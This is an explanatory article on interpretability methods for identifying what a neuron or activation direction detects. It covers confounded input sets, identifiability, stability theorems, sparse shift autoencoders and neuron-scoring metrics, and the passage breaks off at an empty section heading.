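# Limits of activation-based methods for identifying what a neuron detects

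## What it means for a neuron to detect a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers in those calculations, so nobody knows in advance what any one of them is for. Interpretability research tries to find out afterwards. One of its older approaches is to record how strongly a single neuron responds to many inputs, then name the neuron after whatever the inputs with strong responses seem to have in common, such as dogs, snow or Python code. Such methods are called activation-based because their evidence is the values the neuron takes.

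The label "dog detector" is a hypothesis about a neuron. A neuron that responds more to photographs of dogs than to photographs of cars could be responding to dogs, fur, grass, or anything else that the dog photographs share and the car photographs mostly lack. Whether the recorded activations can show which it is depends heavily on what "detects dogs" means, and researchers use the phrase in several ways.

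### From an input to a single number

A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer has produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. When the previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666.

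The simple function here is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the neuron's value is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum on the same three numbers is about −3.02, so its value is 0.

The network computed the three incoming numbers from the input with the same kind of arithmetic, so a different photograph would change them and the 0.666. Once training has fixed the weights, a neuron is therefore a function that takes an input and returns one number, called the neuron's *activation* on that input. The arithmetic uses only the weights and the outputs of earlier neurons, and none of these is labeled "dog". Working out how the activation relates to the world requires information from outside the arithmetic.

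Many image networks apply the same weights at each position in the picture, so one neuron produces a map of values. A researcher who wants a single number can take the highest or the average. In a language model, a neuron produces a value for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes how researchers pool these values when the concept belongs to a whole phrase or sentence.

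Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the word *unit* for any single number that is a function of the network's input, so a unit need not be a neuron. It can also be a *direction* in activation space, whose activation is a weighted sum of the activations of the neurons in a layer. The layer in Feucht and Bau's example has three neurons, with activations of 0.67, 1.57 and 0, so a direction with weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 has an activation of about 1.66. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

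The other sort comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero on any given input, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list as closely as it can. Each number in the list is a *latent*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents for the language model GPT-4. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognisable thing. But a latent is still a function from inputs to a number, so its name needs the same kind of support as a neuron's.

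A *concept* is a property that an input has or lacks, such as "contains a dog", "is in French" or "ends in -ed". The *probing dataset* is the collection of inputs on which a researcher records a unit's activations in order to interpret it. The recorded activations form a list with one value per input. A second list has a one for each input that has the concept and a zero for each input that lacks it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that nearly all the seemingly different ways of scoring a unit's description in 19 earlier studies amount to comparing two such lists. Both lists cover only the inputs in the probing dataset.

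### Three claims in one sentence

"This neuron detects dogs" can mean any of three things. The *dataset claim* is that the neuron's activation is high on the dog inputs in a particular probing dataset and low on the rest. The *general claim* is that the activation would track dogs on any input, including wolves, toy dogs, line drawings and partly hidden dogs. The *use claim* is that later layers of the network use a high activation as a sign of a dog, so that raising or lowering the activation changes the output roughly as adding or removing a dog would.

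The dataset claim can be true of a neuron even if the general claim is false. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass and nothing else does, a neuron that detects grass will pass as a dog detector on that dataset. A neuron may also track dogs perfectly without affecting the network's output, in which case the general claim is true but the use claim is false. Sharkey and colleagues point out that classifiers trained to detect a concept from a network's activations can succeed using activations that have no causal connection to the output.

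Less obviously, the use claim can hold while the general claim fails. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responds to face-like objects, such as electrical outlets, exactly as it does to faces. Judged by correlation alone, the region carries information about "faces or face-like objects", and its response to an outlet is not an error. If we also assume that the region's task is to find other people, the same response is an error. Similarly, a network might rely on a unit as its dog signal even though wolves also activate it. Correlation alone gives no reason to call the unit a dog detector that errs on wolves rather than a dog-or-wolf detector that never errs.

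Philosophers make a similar distinction. Harding's (2023) criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require both that a pattern of activations bears information about a property and that the system uses this information to perform its task. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish six levels, from "some decoder can read this from the activations" to "this account predicts what the network does under new interventions". They add that one level does not always imply the next, which is also true of the three claims here.

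The use claim has two parts: that the network relies on the neuron, and that it relies on it as a detector of the named concept. It is easy to establish the first and claim both. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a scene-classifying network in which experimenters matched a single unit to snow and then set it to zero. Accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10 percent, so the network evidently relies on that unit for ski resorts. The drop fits the name "snow", but it would also fit "white slope" or anything else common in pictures of skiing. Baker and colleagues make the same point about frogs. Experimenters found the neural activity that supports prey-catching, but researchers still debate exactly what it represents.

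Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different claims.

| What the researcher does | What the result bears on |
|---|---|
| Compares activations on two sets of inputs, or reads through the inputs with the highest activations | The dataset claim |
| Repeats the recording on a different probing dataset | The general claim, as far as the new inputs reach |
| Predicts activations on new inputs from a written description | The general claim |
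| Searches for an input that drives the activation as high as possible | The general claim, which a single odd input can undermine |
| Removes or changes the activation and measures the output | The use claim |
| Scores the parts of one input by their contribution (feature attribution) | What an activation or output depended on, for that input only |
| Tries a scoring method on neurons whose concept is already known | The reliability of the method, and only indirectly any claim about a new unit |

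Whether the dataset claim supports the general claim at all depends partly on how many other concepts would have produced the same record.

### From concept to unit, and from unit to concept

Researchers use two approaches to name units. In Sharkey and colleagues' words, one "identifies network components for given roles" and the other "identifies the roles of network components".

Starting from a concept, a researcher collects inputs with and without it and looks for units whose activations differ between the two sets. The simplest method, a two-set comparison, records each unit's activations on both sets and ranks the units by the difference. Another is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. Feucht and Bau describe a version by Gurnee and colleagues that limits the probe to a few neurons at a time, or just one, and that found individual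 neurons in language models for properties such as "is Python code". Neuroscientists have long worked this way. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of showing people faces and then objects to find the parts of the brain that respond more to faces, and they caution that the result is a correlation.

Someone who starts from a unit and looks for the concept it detects usually begins by reading the inputs that activate it most. Sajjad and colleagues describe a study in which Kádár and others extracted, for each neuron, the 20 five-word stretches of text with the highest activations and worked out by hand what they had in common. Other methods match the unit against a list of labelled concepts, or compute an artificial input that makes the activation as high as possible (activation maximisation). This approach also has an older counterpart in neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel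 mapped what individual cells in the visual cortex respond to and found cells tuned to edges.

A researcher who starts from a concept can find only what somebody has already thought of and could define well enough to label. Starting from a unit removes that restriction, but a person or language model still has to put the pattern into words, and will choose familiar ones. Both approaches also rank units or inputs, and something always ranks first. Some unit will separate dogs from cars better than all the others even if no unit in the network is about dogs, and some inputs will produce the highest activations even if they have nothing worth naming in common. In a comparison by Sajjad and colleagues, only ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, and attribution connect their interpretations to the network's predictions, unlike methods based on reading activations, comparing them with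 labels or training probes. Work from either direction therefore mostly supports the dataset claim, and the other two claims need further evidence.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

A unit often detects more than one concept. It is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts, such as dogs and French text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that real networks often mix polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons within a layer, and that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1.

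The best-known explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. In an example adapted from Shi and colleagues, a single number equals 1 when the input contains a dog, −1 when it is in French, and 0 when neither is true. A later layer can recover "dog" by applying ReLU to the number and "French" by applying ReLU to its negative. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to 0 and the network detects neither. Such errors are uncommon when the features are rare. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand.

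Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Two features may have perpendicular directions that run diagonally between two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues also report work in which polysemantic neurons arose by accident in networks with more than enough neurons, because the random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. They say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in real trained models.

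Whether the things a unit responds to are unrelated is also the observer's judgement. Someone who lacked the concept of a mammal would think that a unit that responds to whales and bats but not to sharks and birds mixes two unrelated things. Some apparent polysemanticity may arise this way, and activations alone would not show how much.

### Monitoring and editing

All this would matter less if the names served only as captions. But people want to act on them, and in different ways.

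A monitor reads a unit while a model is running and raises an alarm when the unit's activation is high. This requires the general claim to hold, at least on the inputs the model will meet in service. Those inputs may differ from the probing dataset, which probably contains few of the dangerous ones. The use claim is less important. Sharkey and colleagues observe that it may be hard to distinguish the parts of a model that merely recognise deception from the parts that cause it, but that a method flagging both could still help catch the latter. Such a method would also raise false alarms, for instance when the model is summarising a novel about a swindler.

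Editing a model by switching off a unit is more demanding, because it relies on both the use claim and knowledge of what else the unit affects. This sometimes works. Feucht and Bau describe an image generator trained on pictures of churches, in which setting twenty "tree" units to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels from the output. In the same line of work, turning up "door" units made the generator draw extra doors, but only where a door would make sense, so not in the sky. Even when a unit has the effect you would expect from its name, then, that effect can depend on the surroundings. And if the unit is polysemantic, an edit meant to stop a model from mentioning dogs may also damage its French, which nobody will notice unless they test it.

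## Why a difference between two input sets fits many concepts

Suppose a researcher finds that one neuron's average activation is 3.1 on 500 photographs of dogs and 0.2 on 500 photographs of cars. The neuron evidently responds differently to the two sets, but the researcher can't conclude from this that it is a dog detector.

The usual summary of such a comparison is the *mean activation difference*. If set A holds the inputs with the concept and set B the inputs without it, then

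mean activation difference = (average activation on A) − (average activation on B),

which comes to 2.9 here. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, list it with correlation and several other scores that researchers use to match units with concepts. Nothing in the formula refers to dogs. It refers to two sets of photographs, and the word "dogs" comes from the researcher, who had dogs in mind when choosing them.

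### Two detectors with the same record

Suppose every input in set A has two properties, g and h, and no input in set B has either. A g-detector outputs 1 if the input has g and 0 if it doesn't, and an h-detector does the same for h. Both detectors output 1 on every input in A and 0 on every input in B. Their activations on these sets are therefore identical, even though their outputs would differ on any input that has only one of the properties.

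Like the average, a correlation, a significance test or the accuracy of a trained probe would come out the same for both detectors, because the numbers that go into the calculation are the same. This holds for any statistic calculated from those numbers.

Dogs and cars differ in a great many ways, and each difference is a candidate for what the neuron detects.

| What the neuron might detect | A photograph on which it would be high and a dog detector low |
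|---|---|
| Animals | A horse |
| Fur | A fur coat |
| Eyes | A doll's face |
| Grass | An empty lawn |
| Anything that isn't metal | A wooden chair |

Neither set contains any of these photographs. The last row is the least intuitive, since such a neuron does not respond specifically to dogs. It is active for nearly everything but inactive for cars.

In real photographs, some dogs lie on sofas and some cars stand on lawns, so a grass detector and a dog detector would not activate on exactly the same images. This is of limited help because the researcher doesn't know how large a difference in mean activation a dog detector should produce. If 80 percent of the dog photographs and 10 percent of the car photographs contain grass, a neuron that takes the value 5 on grass and 0 otherwise has a difference of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. A perfect dog detector that takes the value 2 on dogs and 0 otherwise has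 a difference of only 2, so ranking neurons by this difference would place the grass neuron above it.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much this matters in practice, using the image classifier ResNet50 and 148 concepts such as horse, car and building. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without. They then ran the horse probe, for example, on more photographs without horses, kept 50 that it wrongly classed as horses, and trained a new probe to tell these from other horse-free photographs. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the new probes told photographs with the concept from those without it 74 percent of the time, even though their training sets contained no examples of the concept. The ordinary probes scored 81 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

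Scenery may not account for all of the 74 percent. Some of the images misclassified as horses may have shown cows, which have much in common with horses. But a direction in activation space that represents "large animal in a field" still does not represent horses specifically, and its accuracy would not reveal this. When the researchers generated images to match the ordinary car probe as closely as possible, the images appeared to contain road and vegetation.

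Brain imaging studies have the same weakness when they use cognitive subtraction, which subtracts the activity in one condition from the activity in another. This method assumes that the two conditions differ in only one mental operation. *Mind the gap*, a review of research on creativity, calls this assumption "pure insertion" and gives an example where it fails, in which researchers compare problems that people solve with a sudden "Aha!" to problems that they solve by analysis. People who have a sudden insight have often first got stuck and then recast the problem, so a difference in brain activity could come from any of these steps. A comparison between photographs of dogs and photographs of cars is much further from meeting the assumption than this example is.

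### Counting the detectors that fit

A small artificial example lets us quantify the ambiguity. Suppose photographs vary in only four yes-or-no properties: whether the scene contains a dog, contains grass, is in daylight, and is free of metal. These properties can occur in any combination, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of photograph. An on-off detector is a rule that assigns "on" or "off" to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules.

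Suppose a neuron is either on or off, depending only on whether a photograph shows a dog, grass, daylight and metal. These four features can combine in 16 ways, and a rule for the neuron specifies on or off for each combination. Every photograph in set A shows a dog on grass in daylight with no metal, and every photograph in set B shows a car in a garage at night with no dog or grass. If the neuron is on for A and off for B, we know its response to two combinations but not the other 14, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules still fit, a quarter of all possible rules. Real neurons take graded values, so the true number of candidates is larger.

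Most of the 16,384 rules are absurd, such as "on for dogs in daylight, and also for metal on grass at night". A reader could exclude them on the grounds that a trained network is unlikely to have learned them. But even if a rule must be a plain list of requirements, such as "dog" or "dog and daylight", fifteen rules still fit, because any one of the four properties of set A will work, as will any combination of them. Allowing only single properties still leaves four rules: dog, grass, daylight and no metal.

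We can't choose among these four concepts by simplicity, because "grass" is no more complicated than "dog". The concepts people find natural aren't a good guide to what is useful to a network, either. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies in which image models recognised elephants by their hide more than their shape, and identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A finger detector would therefore separate such pictures of fish from pictures of cars very well.

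### What a third set removes

A third set could show dogs in a garage at night, with metal in view and no grass. If the neuron is on for these too, it doesn't require grass, daylight or the absence of metal, so only "dog" still fits out of the 15 lists of requirements. If the neuron is off, "dog" is ruled out and the other 14 lists remain.

If the rules are not restricted to lists, either result removes exactly half of them, leaving 8,192. If the neuron is on, "dog or grass" is one of these. Testing each further kind of photograph halves the number again.

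| Kinds of photograph tested, out of 16 | On-off rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 8,192 |
| 8 | 256 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 |

The conclusion "dog" after three sets therefore depends on both the recordings and a decision to consider only lists of requirements. That decision may well be reasonable, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's use of statistics, asks researchers to report such restrictions so that readers can "treat this as an assumption rather than a finding".

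### Full factorial designs and the property nobody listed

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the listed properties, here all 16. This leaves only one rule that fits the results, without assuming which rules are sensible. It can also reveal interactions, such as a neuron responding to dogs only in daylight, which comparing A with B would never show. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to one kind of brain imaging, similarly recommends a variety of control conditions, citing a classic study of face processing that used several, and describes interaction designs as a way to go beyond subtraction.

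Each additional property doubles the number of sets, so ten properties need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. Some combinations are impossible, such as a dog that isn't an animal, but their absence does no harm because two rules that differ only on impossible photographs always give the same results in practice. Rare combinations are more of a problem, since the researcher has to find or make them.

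A more serious limit is that the design covers only the properties that somebody thought to list. Suppose that photographers tend to blur the background behind dogs, and blur wasn't on the list. With five properties there are 32 kinds of photograph and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. If blur never varies within any of the 16 sets, the experiment shows how the neuron responds to only 16 of the 32 kinds. That leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules, as many as the researcher thought there were before starting. In the worst case, the background is blurred in every set with dogs and sharp in every set without them, and the factorial experiment can't distinguish a blur detector from a dog detector.

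Experimenters in other fields deal with properties they haven't listed by randomising. In a drug trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so other differences between the patients tend to even out whether or not anyone has thought of them. Researchers can't randomly assign dogs to existing photographs, but they can come close by editing the photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of their test photographs with random images that didn't contain the concept. This breaks the link between the object and anything behind it, such as grass, roads or blur.

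The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 percent. The researchers had also built directions in activation space by subtracting average activations, so that each component is one neuron's mean activation difference. Accuracy with these directions fell from 80 to 54 percent, not far above guessing. Some of the loss could be due to the edited pictures looking unlike anything in the network's training data. That probably isn't the main cause, because probes trained to match the object's outline lost only about 4 points, though they started much lower, at 63 percent. Random backgrounds don't change the fur and eyes, because these are part of the dog.

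Researchers identify face cells in monkeys with a two-set comparison, picking cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. With stricter controls, *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* found that such cells in two monkeys didn't need a visible face to respond. They responded more to the part of a picture where something covered the face than to parts with no face at all.

*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* used pictures of objects in which people tend to see a face, along with matched control pictures. The researchers selected ten illusory faces and ten controls that people had rated about equally face-like (2.9 and 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 10). The cells still responded slightly more to the illusory faces. The researchers found this hard to interpret, but it counts against the idea that the cells simply measure how face-like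 people find a picture.

Experiments always leave some inputs untested. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) discusses a patient's neuron that responded to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown the patient about 100 images, and some of them later estimated that 50 to 150 other images would also activate the neuron.

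Gale and colleagues studied small artificial networks so that they could test each neuron on every pattern in the task. The inputs were strings of 500 ones and zeros in ten classes, and the task included only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁵⁰ possible strings of that length. They accept this limit and leave experimenters and reviewers to decide which data are reasonable to test. In their example, a network has learned to recognise tanks from pictures in which tanks appear with blue sky. Whether one of its neurons seems to detect tanks or sky depends on which pictures are used to test it.

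### What an average leaves out

Even without confounds, the mean activation difference can't distinguish a neuron that responds weakly to every photograph in a set from one that responds strongly to only a few. Suppose that set A has four photographs of dogs and that both neurons have an activation of 0 on every photograph in set B. If one neuron has activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on set A and the other has 4, 0, 0 and 0, both have a difference of 1. But the second responds to only one of the four photographs, so it doesn't detect dogs in general.

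In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found a real case in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They recorded its units on 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly. Their score is the mean activation difference divided by the sum of the two averages, so it can't exceed 1. One unit scored 0.92 for Monarch butterflies, which means its average activation on Monarchs was 24 times its average on the other photographs. By this measure it looks like an excellent butterfly detector.

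The individual activations are evidence against calling the unit a Monarch detector. On the Monarch photographs they ranged from 0 to 95, with an average of about 39, and 72 of those photographs, or 5.8 percent, gave exactly 0. Of the 60 photographs with the highest activations, 59 were Monarchs, but the other 1,182 of the 1,241 Monarchs ranked lower, mixed in with other photographs. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, more than 99 percent of the photographs above it contained something else. This is partly because other photographs outnumbered Monarchs by about 580 to 1, so even a modest rate of response to them would put far more of them than Monarchs above the threshold. But raising the threshold far enough to exclude them also excludes most of the Monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown features that Monarchs have more often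 than other classes do.

High scores were common in a later layer of AlexNet, where 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 for some class. The mean activation difference also performs poorly when researchers test it on neurons whose concept they already know.

Plotting all the activations instead of averaging them fixes this problem, but the dog detector and the fur detector would still have the same plot.

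### Why more photographs of the same kind don't help

A hundred times as many photographs would make the estimate of the mean activation difference ten times as precise, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But if all the new dogs have fur and eyes and stand on grass, every candidate concept that fitted before still fits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which larger samples and better statistics reduce, from *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. According to the paper, better estimates of uncertainty don't by themselves resolve non-identifiability.

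The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond. They had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests. The same error can occur when someone compares the activations of 4,096 neurons on two input sets. If they accept any difference that would arise by chance at most one time in twenty, they should expect about 200 neurons to pass even if none responds to anything relevant. A standard correction removes most of these false positives, but it doesn't help determine whether a neuron with a real difference detects dogs or fur.

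A larger sample can help if it includes exceptions. Among 10,000 photographs of dogs, some will show dogs on sofas, which is evidence that the shared concept isn't grass. But the method must give these exceptions enough weight, and averaging doesn't. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the number of examples per concept from 10 to 250, ordinary probes kept getting more accurate, but directions made by subtracting averages did not. Their explanation is that if 99 out of 100 positive examples share a misleading feature, the one exception hardly moves the average, whereas a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it.

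### Assumptions that restore identification

It is still possible to find out what a neuron detects. In the example with four properties, three sets were enough once the researcher had agreed to consider only lists of requirements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an explanation identifiable if exactly one member of an agreed class of explanations best answers an agreed set of questions about the network. A researcher can make an explanation identifiable by shrinking the class or asking more questions. If some explanation in the class answers every question correctly, dropping questions doesn't help, because it cannot rule out any explanation that already answered them all. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them, which in the running example would mean labeling the neuron "dog, fur, grass or absence of metal".

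Yan and colleagues fix the list of candidate concepts in advance. They observe that naming a neuron is roughly machine learning in reverse, because it involves searching for a concept that matches a given part of a network, rather than a network that matches a given concept. So a standard result from learning theory, which limits how far performance on a sample can differ from performance on the whole population, also applies to naming neurons.

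Their theorem concerns the similarity between a unit and a concept. One simple measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit, reduced to on or off, agrees with the concept. Let C be the number of concepts on the list, n the number of inputs in the probing dataset, and δ the chance of failure that the researcher will accept. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy measured on the dataset is within

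r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

of the true accuracy in the population, for every concept on the list at once. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. It follows that the concept with the highest measured accuracy falls short of the best concept on the list by at most 2r, or 0.046. The length of the list matters surprisingly little. With a million concepts, r rises only to 0.030.

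The theorem assumes that the list is finite and that the probing dataset is an independent random sample from the population. The first assumption is easy to satisfy, but it makes "best" mean only the best on the list. If "fur" isn't on the list, "dog" may win even though the theorem's guarantee holds.

The second assumption limits the conclusion to inputs like those in the sample. If all the dogs in the population stand on grass and nothing else does, "dog" and "grass" have the same true similarity to the neuron, and the guarantee holds whichever of them the method picks. Hand-picked dog and car photographs are, at best, a sample of the photographs people pick when they want dogs and cars. So the theorem usefully extends the dataset claim to the population the dataset was drawn from, but it doesn't establish the general claim.

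Yan and colleagues motivate their work with a chest X-ray model in which a neuron is thought to represent lung opacity but responds to markings that one hospital adds to its images. If the markings and the opacity occur together throughout the population, the theorem won't reveal the mistake.

A measure can be estimated precisely and still be uninformative. In one simulation, the unit is on for 5 percent of inputs and the concept occurs in 0.1 percent. The two agree on 95.08 percent of inputs, but a concept that never occurs would agree with the unit on 95 percent.

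### What stability guarantees

Yan and colleagues also ask whether the answer would change with a different probing dataset. They create 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original, by drawing inputs from it at random with repetition. They run the naming method on each dataset and count how often it picks each concept. They then report a set of concepts instead of a single name, adding the most frequently picked first until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

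Network Dissection compares a neuron's responses with labelled regions of images. On ResNet-50, its most frequent choice of concept for a neuron came up in 79 percent of runs on average, and about two concepts covered 90 percent of runs. On another network, ConvNeXt, the most frequent choice came up in only 28 percent of runs, and covering 90 percent took about seven concepts. A researcher who ran the method once on ConvNeXt would have a name for each neuron and no sign that a slightly different sample would probably give another.

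A theorem also puts a lower limit on the probability that the reported set contains the right concept. If the right concept weren't in the set, every run that returned a concept in the set must have missed the right one, which is unlikely if each run rarely misses. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse one dataset, so the stated probability is best taken as approximate.

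The theorem also requires that the right concept be on the list and that its true similarity to the neuron exceed that of every other concept by some margin Δ. When similarity is measured by accuracy, the chance that a run on a fresh sample picks the wrong concept is at most 2C·exp(−nΔ²/2). With 1,000 concepts (C), 10,000 inputs (n) and a margin of 0.05, this bound is about 0.7 percent. With a margin of 0.02, the bound is far above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

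When two concepts are perfectly confounded, the margin between them is zero. If "dog" and "grass" always occur together in the full dataset, they tie on it and on every resample. A program that breaks ties alphabetically will then return "dog" 100 times out of 100, but this stability is no evidence for "dog" over "grass".

### Recovering concepts from pairs that differ in several ways

The other kind of guarantee comes from work on sparse autoencoders, though ordinary sparse autoencoders still have the problem this section describes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that their latents are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that studies using sparse autoencoders make without formally stating them, including that the latents match the model's true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them,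 and that each latent corresponds to a single concept.

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) prove a result from stated assumptions. Their method uses pairs of texts. In one example, the first text describes a round frame that is pretty, pink and matte, and the second a round frame that is ugly, grey and metallic. Nobody needs to label which properties changed. The researchers subtract the activations that a language model produces for the first text from those for the second. They then train an autoencoder to rebuild this difference from a short list of numbers, while limiting how many of them are non-zero on average.

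The result depends on the limit on how many numbers can be non-zero, as an example with two concepts shows. If some pairs differ only in gender and others only in language, the changes, written as (gender, language), are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the limit, an autoencoder could just as well use the sum and the difference of the two concepts as its numbers. The same changes would become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the decoder could still rebuild the activations without error. But every pair would then need two non-zero numbers instead of one, so the limit excludes this mixture.

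Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best solution recovers each varying concept separately, up to order and scale. Each number in the list tracks one concept, but the theorem doesn't determine which concept it tracks, what units it is in, or whether a higher number means masculine or feminine.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The activations must be a linear function of the concepts. The concepts that vary must have linearly independent directions in activation space, so they can't outnumber its dimensions. The changes must be diverse enough to cover all the varying concepts. For any two of these concepts, some input pairs must change one but not the other, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

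If gender and language always changed together and by equal amounts, every change would be a multiple of (1, 1). Taking the sum and difference turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), so the wrong solution would look simpler than the right one. The method therefore assumes that no two concepts always change together, which a factorial design tries to ensure, but it doesn't require the researcher to label anything. The assumption still allows all concepts but one to change in every pair, as long as each concept stays fixed in some pairs.

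The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary and how many change in a typical pair. The researchers didn't know either number for real text, so they made the list of concepts as long as the model's activation vector. They suggest that any two prompts from a dataset can serve as a pair. But two unrelated sentences can differ in many ways, quite possibly more than the activations have dimensions, and in that case the theorem doesn't apply.

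The researchers tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Their score is 1 if each recovered number perfectly matches one labelled concept.

| Text pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Existing sparse autoencoder (GemmaScope) | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
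| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large in the second row, where the researchers built the data to satisfy the assumptions and the correlation causes errors in the other methods. It is smaller on the more natural datasets, and for refusal it is well within the variation between training runs. Where labels exist, a probe trained on them does much better on these datasets. Joshi and colleagues claim only that their method makes explicit when a direction is identifiable, not that it is better than ordinary sparse autoencoders in general.

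The method finds new directions but does not show what any existing neuron detects. It will not find a direction for a concept that never changes within a pair, and it does not label the directions it does find. To identify what a direction represents, Joshi and colleagues suggest adding it to the model's activations and seeing how the generated text changes. For the biographies, they instead chose the direction that correlated best with the gender labels, then checked it by counting masculine and feminine pronouns in the generated text. That direction may well represent gender, but it may also represent which pronoun comes next, since the two almost always agree in English biographies.

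## Testing the scores on neurons whose concept is known

Researchers know in advance what a few neurons detect. The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each class, and training pushes the "beagle" neuron to activate strongly on beagles and weakly on everything else. Researchers can use such a neuron to check a score. A good score should be higher for the description "beagle" than for "dog", which is too broad, or "sleeping beagle", which is too narrow.

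Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores, including the mean activation difference, on neurons whose concept is known. Their framework, NeuronEval, compares a neuron's list of activations with a list of concept labels. The 19 earlier studies it covers differ in the scoring formula, the source of the labels (a labelled dataset, human raters, a model's guesses or the prompts used to generate images), the choice of inputs, and whether each value belongs to a whole input, a word or a pixel. Changing only the formula shows how much it matters.

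### A neuron for pets

Their introductory example has six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is on for the first three and off for the others. Three common scores compare the pictures that activate the neuron with the pictures that have the concept:

recall = (pictures with the concept that activate the neuron) / (all pictures that activate the neuron)

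precision = (pictures with the concept that activate the neuron) / (all pictures with the concept)

intersection over union (IoU) = (pictures with the concept that activate the neuron) / (pictures that have the concept, activate the neuron, or both)

Recall and precision here describe how well the concept predicts when the neuron will be on. In papers that use the neuron to predict the concept, the two terms are swapped.

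| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect mark as "pet", and precision gives a perfect mark to "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out "pet".

Perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people a neuron's top-activating inputs and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall. The raters never see the bear, so they can't notice that "animal" is wrong.

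Real activations are graded, so these three scores need a threshold, such as counting the highest 5 percent of activations as "on". Correlation doesn't need one. If a is the activation on an input and c is 1 or 0 for the concept, then

correlation = average of (a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c), divided by (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c).

For the six pictures, the correlation is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because all six pictures show an animal, so c never varies.

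### Removing and adding labels

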